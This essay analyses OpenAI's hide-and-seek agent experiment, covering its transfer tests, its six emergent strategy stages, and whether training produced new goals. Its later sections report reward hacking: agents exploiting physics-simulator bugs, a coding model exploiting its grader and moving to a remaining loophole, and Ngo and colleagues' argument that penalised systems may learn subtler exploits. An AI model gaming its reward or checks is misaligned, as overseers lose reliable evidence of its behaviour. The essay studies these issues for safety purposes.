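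Hide-and-seek pretraining beat both alternatives on three of the five tests, but the margins were small and each comparison used only a few seeds. OpenAI wrote in its post that pretraining "does not drastically improve performance or convergence time". Quanta Magazine was more hopeful, describing strategies "that could transfer to the real world" in its article's subheading. The tests required much less transfer than that, since the agents had the same simulated bodies and boxes as in hide-and-seek.

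Shelter Construction is the strangest result. Hiders had been building shelters since about 25 million episodes into training, yet a network with that experience learned to enclose a cylinder slightly more slowly than one that had never moved a box. Hiders build around themselves, though, often against an existing wall, while the test requires a shelter around a separate object. The equal final scores may also mean that the task was easy enough for any of the networks to learn with sufficient practice, in which case only the speed of learning could have shown an advantage.

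Unlike in the other four tests, in Object Counting the researchers froze the network and trained only a small classifier on its memory, so the test measures what the memory contains, not what the agent can do. If each box is equally likely to go left or right, always answering "three each" is correct in 20 of the 64 possible cases, or 31 percent. To do better, a network must retain some trace of earlier observations, but even a recurrent network with random weights does this, because each new observation changes its internal state in a way that depends on the earlier ones. A good score is therefore weak evidence of a learned skill, and the researchers cautioned that this test may not track skill.

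### Comparing the six stages

The researchers also ran the tests on checkpoints from all six stages, which is the closest they came to measuring how much training had changed the agents. Performance on Lock and Return improved steadily, and the stage 6 checkpoint did 20 percent better than the stage 1 checkpoint. The network did well on Object Counting in stage 1 but then lost this ability. Scores on the two construction tests had little relation to the stage.

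The 20 percent gain is modest for the amount of training it took. According to Quanta, fort building emerged after 25 million games and surf defense after 458 million, so the last checkpoint had trained on at least 18 times as many games as the first. The gain averages about 3.7 percent, compounded, for each of the five transitions between stages.

The gain may not come from the stages either. An agent that plays hundreds of millions of games among random walls gets a lot of practice at finding its way, whatever its opponents do. One could test this by training agents for just as long against opponents frozen in the first stage. If their Lock and Return scores also rose by 20 percent, practice alone would explain the gain.

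The shift from chasing to fort building had almost no apparent effect on scores in the construction test, where agents place boxes on target sites. This result is more informative because that shift was the one most likely to help. The change was obvious to anyone watching the games, and the test appears to measure the same skill.

The decline on Object Counting shows that later checkpoints did not retain everything earlier ones had learned. One possible reason is that remembering which way something went behind a wall helps an agent in a chase. This memory may matter less later in training, when the hiders have locked many of the important objects, because a locked box stays where the agent last saw it. The researchers did not test this explanation, and their doubts about what Object Counting measures also apply here.

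### Why the skills were hard to reuse

The researchers blamed the mixed results on "entangled" skills, meaning that the network had not learned to move a box as a separate ability that it could call on for a new purpose. A simplified picture shows what this involves. To build a fort, a hider has to work out where a box should go and then get it there. Suppose the network's choice of action in situation $o$ has the form

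$$a = \text{move}\big(o,\ \text{target}(o)\big),$$

where "target" works out the place for the box and "move" chooses the next push or grab. Construction From Blueprint supplies its own target $x$, so the agent needs

$$a = \text{move}(o,\ x).$$

Hide-and-seek never gave the agents a target chosen by someone else, and nothing in the training algorithm favored keeping the target separate from the rest of the behavior. If the two were separate, fine-tuning would only have to replace the target. But training could just as well have produced a single function from situations to actions that works when seekers are frozen nearby and the preparation time is running out. The test has no seekers and no fort to plan, so the conditions that used to trigger the behavior are missing.

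Where pretraining did help, the researchers suspected that the network was reusing features rather than skills. A feature is an internal signal, such as the distance to the nearest wall or the position of a box the agent can no longer see. Such signals are useful in almost any task in this world. If so, even the advantage in Construction From Blueprint comes from better perception rather than years of simulated building work. This is a conjecture, because the tests compare scores and do not separate features from skills.

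OpenAI's team knew from watching the agents play that they had the "latent skill" to move objects precisely, but the agents could not use it in other contexts after a small amount of fine-tuning. More fine-tuning might have enabled them to. The team expected agents to develop more general skills in more varied environments, where they would have to use a skill for several purposes. Hide-and-seek already varied the walls, the boxes and the number of agents, but the purpose of moving a box hardly varied.

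Igor Mordatch, one of the project's researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the agents' behavior seemed humanlike but that it was unclear whether they organized knowledge the way humans do. In the same article, Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one particular niche or to make them able to solve unfamiliar problems, as humans and higher animals can. The transfer tests had already examined a similar question, and their results mostly suggest that the agents were fitted to a niche.

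The pretrained agents in *AgentGarten*, by contrast, used the same note-taking method in hide-and-seek and several other worlds, and their results improved across rounds in each. They had their general abilities before the first game, so their improvement across worlds is evidence about pretraining and provides little evidence about what competition taught them.

### New tactics, new abilities and new aims

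"How far" can refer to a change in tactics, in general abilities or in aims, and the evidence for each is different.

The change in tactics is well documented, while the transfer tests give only mixed evidence of new general abilities.

Aims are harder to observe, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) gives a definition that shows what to look for. A policy plans toward internally represented goals if it represents outcomes it could influence, represents predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions it predicts will lead to a favored set of outcomes. How far existing policies do this is, according to the paper, an open question. For the first condition, it cites the Capture the Flag agents, which had individual neurons that responded when a teammate was holding the flag. OpenAI published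 no comparable search for goals inside the hide-and-seek network.

The reward in hide-and-seek stayed the same from the first game to the last, but a fixed reward can train a policy to pursue something other than what the reward was for. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy example by Langosco and colleagues in which agents earned rewards for opening boxes and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and boxes scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. The researchers could not have seen this from behavior in the training games, where collecting keys and opening boxes went together.

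A similar test would be possible in hide-and-seek. Hiders lock ramps away because seekers climb them. If the designers removed the seekers' ability to climb, locking ramps would no longer help hiders hide. A hider that still spent its preparation time on the ramps could be acting out of habit, or ramp locking could have become something like a goal in itself. Telling which would require looking inside the network or varying the game further. Without any such test, there is no evidence that the hide-and-seek agents developed new aims, or that they had aims in this sense at all.

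*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the experiment as a case in which agents "learned to use tools as an instrumental goal", meaning a goal pursued because it helps achieve another. This is correct if it means only that the agents learned to use tools and that doing so raised their reward, but no one measured whether the network represented tool use as a step toward staying hidden.

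The other, Carlsmith (2021), notes more carefully in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that hiders have an incentive to lock ramps away even though ramps are of no direct use to them. This incentive is a fact about the game, so one can calculate it without knowing anything about the network. In the earlier example with invented times, locking the ramps is worth 208 points to each hider. Any training method that increases reward will tend to favor this behavior, whether or not the resulting policy plans.

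According to Dharna and colleagues, the designers wanted strategies that a human player might try, but the score never included that preference. The gap between what they wanted and what the score rewarded was as wide in the first game as in the 380 millionth. Box surfing was therefore not a change of aim, though it may look like one when compared with what the designers wanted.

### From hide-and-seek to a general claim

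The stages of hide-and-seek suggest a broader argument about how much early behavior can tell us. It has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Agents in a long training run can settle on a strategy that looks final and later replace it with one of a different kind.
2. Training can cause this replacement without anyone changing the rules, the reward or the algorithm.
3. People who know the environment well can fail to foresee the new strategy from the agents' earlier play.
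4. Other long training runs, including those of systems that people put to practical use, share the features of hide-and-seek that made this possible.
5. Therefore, training can leave a system's early solutions far behind, and its early behavior is a weak guide to its later behavior.

Hide-and-seek directly supports the first premise if "strategy" means tactics. Even a skeptic quoted by Quanta Magazine, Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the AI company Nnaisense, accepted something like it. He doubted that the project was useful and saw no groundbreaking methods in it because agents had already produced new strategies in Dota and StarCraft.

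The second premise also holds for the published runs, but changes the developers made during training may explain some of OpenAI Five's new styles of play.

The best evidence for the third premise is that the researchers wrongly thought ramp defense was the last stage, although none of the strategies up to then had surprised them. Their mistake was about the later part of the run, which is the part that matters for the argument, but it is only one mistake by one team.

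The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least direct support. The main objections are that hide-and-seek may be a special case, or that its agents may have moved less far from their early behavior than the list of stages suggests.

### Did the agents change, or did the problem?

One objection is that the agents' opponents kept changing the problem, so it is unsurprising that the solution changed too. Late changes also occur in grokking, where a neural network first memorizes its training examples and then, long after its score on them is nearly perfect, begins to answer unseen examples correctly. But in the well-known cases, which involve small tables of arithmetic problems, the examples and the scoring rule stay the same throughout, so the late change comes from the network and the training algorithm alone.

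In self-play, part of the change comes from outside the player. Let $J(h,s)$ be the average score of hiders $h$ against seekers $s$, and let $h'$ and $s'$ be the hiders and seekers at a later checkpoint. The change in the hiders' score is

$$J(h',s')-J(h,s)=\big[J(h',s)-J(h,s)\big]+\big[J(h',s')-J(h',s)\big].$$

The first bracket is what the hiders gain from their own learning, measured against the old seekers. The second is the effect of the seekers' learning. With the same invented times as before, hiders without ramp defense score −64 against seekers that use ramps. Locking the ramps raises their score to +144 against the same seekers, a gain of 208. When the seekers learn to surf, the hiders' score falls to −24, a loss of 168. The hiders' net gain is only 40 points, although both sides have changed a great deal. In grokking, the second bracket is always zero because the table of sums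 does not change as the network learns it.

The objection holds against treating hide-and-seek as an example of grokking. A network that groks also has almost nothing left to gain on its training examples, while the seekers facing locked ramps were doing badly and could still gain much more reward.

But the objection does not explain the timing of box surfing very well. In the long period between the hiders learning to lock the ramps and the seekers learning to surf, the hiders' basic defense stayed the same, although they probably became more reliable at it. For most of that time, the seekers faced something close to a fixed problem, and they still found a new kind of solution. One could test how close to fixed the problem was by freezing the hiders at ramp defense and training only the seekers. If the seekers still learned to surf, the last step would be a late change under a fixed objective,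 even though an opponent had set it up.

The Q*bert player and the coding model that began to exploit its grader both changed late in training without a learning opponent. So the objection limits what hide-and-seek can prove, but it doesn't make the conclusion false.

### How much room did the game leave?

Another objection comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, which describes the strategy space of hide-and-seek as "inherently bounded" and says agents are unlikely to go beyond the six stages without changes to the environment. They have at most eleven objects to move and only a few things they can do with them. If they exhaust those possibilities, more training will not take them further, and finding six stages in a small game does not imply that a larger one would produce many more.

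Danny Lange, then head of AI at the game company Unity Technologies, was more optimistic. He told Quanta Magazine that he saw nothing to stop tool use from becoming more and more complex, and wondered whether agents with many tools would invent a ladder. His view is compatible with the researchers' view, because they were describing the game as it stood and also called it very extensible. Lange's prediction needs a richer world, and the transfer tests give little reason to expect that agents would carry much skill into it.

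The claim that the game was exhausted deserves some caution, because the same team had already been wrong once about where the stages end. Going by Quanta's date for surf defense, the published curves continue for only 42 million episodes afterward, about a sixth of the number between ramp defense and box surfing. A seventh stage that took as long to appear as the fifth would have emerged well after the run ended.

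The strategies available to agents also depend on the environment as coded, including its faults, rather than on the designers' list of sensible strategies. Dharna and colleagues report that after OpenAI had dealt with the endless floor, agents kept finding bugs in the physics simulator. Locking down every box and ramp may leave seekers no legitimate way into a fort, but it does not rule out exploiting collision errors.

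For other systems, the bound depends on how varied their training is. *AgentGarten* observes that the environments in which agents practice limit what they can learn, and proposes having AI coding agents write new ones. These new environments would weaken the objection for the systems trained in them. They might also produce the more general skills that OpenAI hoped for, so that training would change abilities as well as tactics. No one has shown either effect over a run as long as the hide-and-seek one.

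### Each stage built on the last

The agents' behavior may also have changed less than the word "stage" implies, since early solutions mostly survived as components of later ones. Hiders in the sixth stage still built forts, as in the second, and still had to deal with the ramps, as in the fourth. They only added the step of locking all the boxes first. Box surfing reused ramp climbing and box dragging, and only riding the box was new.

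This is a good objection to the wording of the conclusion. Box surfing added little to the seekers' skills, but it had a large effect because it made the forts unreliable after they had held for hundreds of millions of episodes. Someone who relies on a system's early behavior, such as a person who had judged the forts safe, usually cares about the effect.

The continuity between stages makes prediction more feasible than the conclusion suggests. If late strategies recombine early skills, developers could list what the agents can already do and search the combinations. Ten skills give 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6, or 30,240, ordered sequences of five different skills, which a simulator can try quickly. But the list would have needed to include grabbing a box while standing on it, the kind of skill nobody had thought to list. A search over raw actions would not need the list, but successful sequences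 would be rare, which is also what delayed the seekers.

### Do systems in use face changing pressures?

The strongest reason to think that hide-and-seek is not a special case is that conditions also change in real use. Ngo and colleagues point out in an endnote that the real world changes constantly, and that a policy still in training alters its own situation by changing its behavior. They mention an agent that learned to chop down trees and cut them all down before it learned to leave some to grow back. The agent had no opponent in that example, and its new problem came from its own success.

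This reply works only for systems that continue to learn. If developers freeze a system's weights before releasing it, new circumstances can still lead to unfamiliar behavior, but there is no further training to produce another stage. Ngo and colleagues themselves assume for most of their argument that training eventually stops. Changing conditions also don't target a system's weaknesses the way an adapting opponent does. The hiders' changes mattered so much because training favored whatever defeated the seekers' current strategy.

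Developers can exert pressure of that kind without meaning to. When they notice unwanted behavior and penalize it, they close off a route to reward, as hiders did by locking the ramps. Ngo and colleagues argue that supervisors would then struggle to tell whether a later policy behaves better or has learned to exploit the reward in less noticeable ways. Their argument concerns systems that know a lot about their own training, which the hide-and-seek agents did not. The coding model did not need such knowledge to provide a small experimental example of the same pressure when it switched to the remaining loophole after researchers had closed the other two.

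The designers were wrong about ramp defense even though they had written the rules, could watch whole games on a screen, and had agents with only a handful of actions. Developers of larger systems seldom have such a clear view. On the other hand, the team was studying what competition would produce and had little reason to look for a way over the walls. People trying to get into the forts, with control of a seeker and a few afternoons, might have found box surfing long before the agents did.
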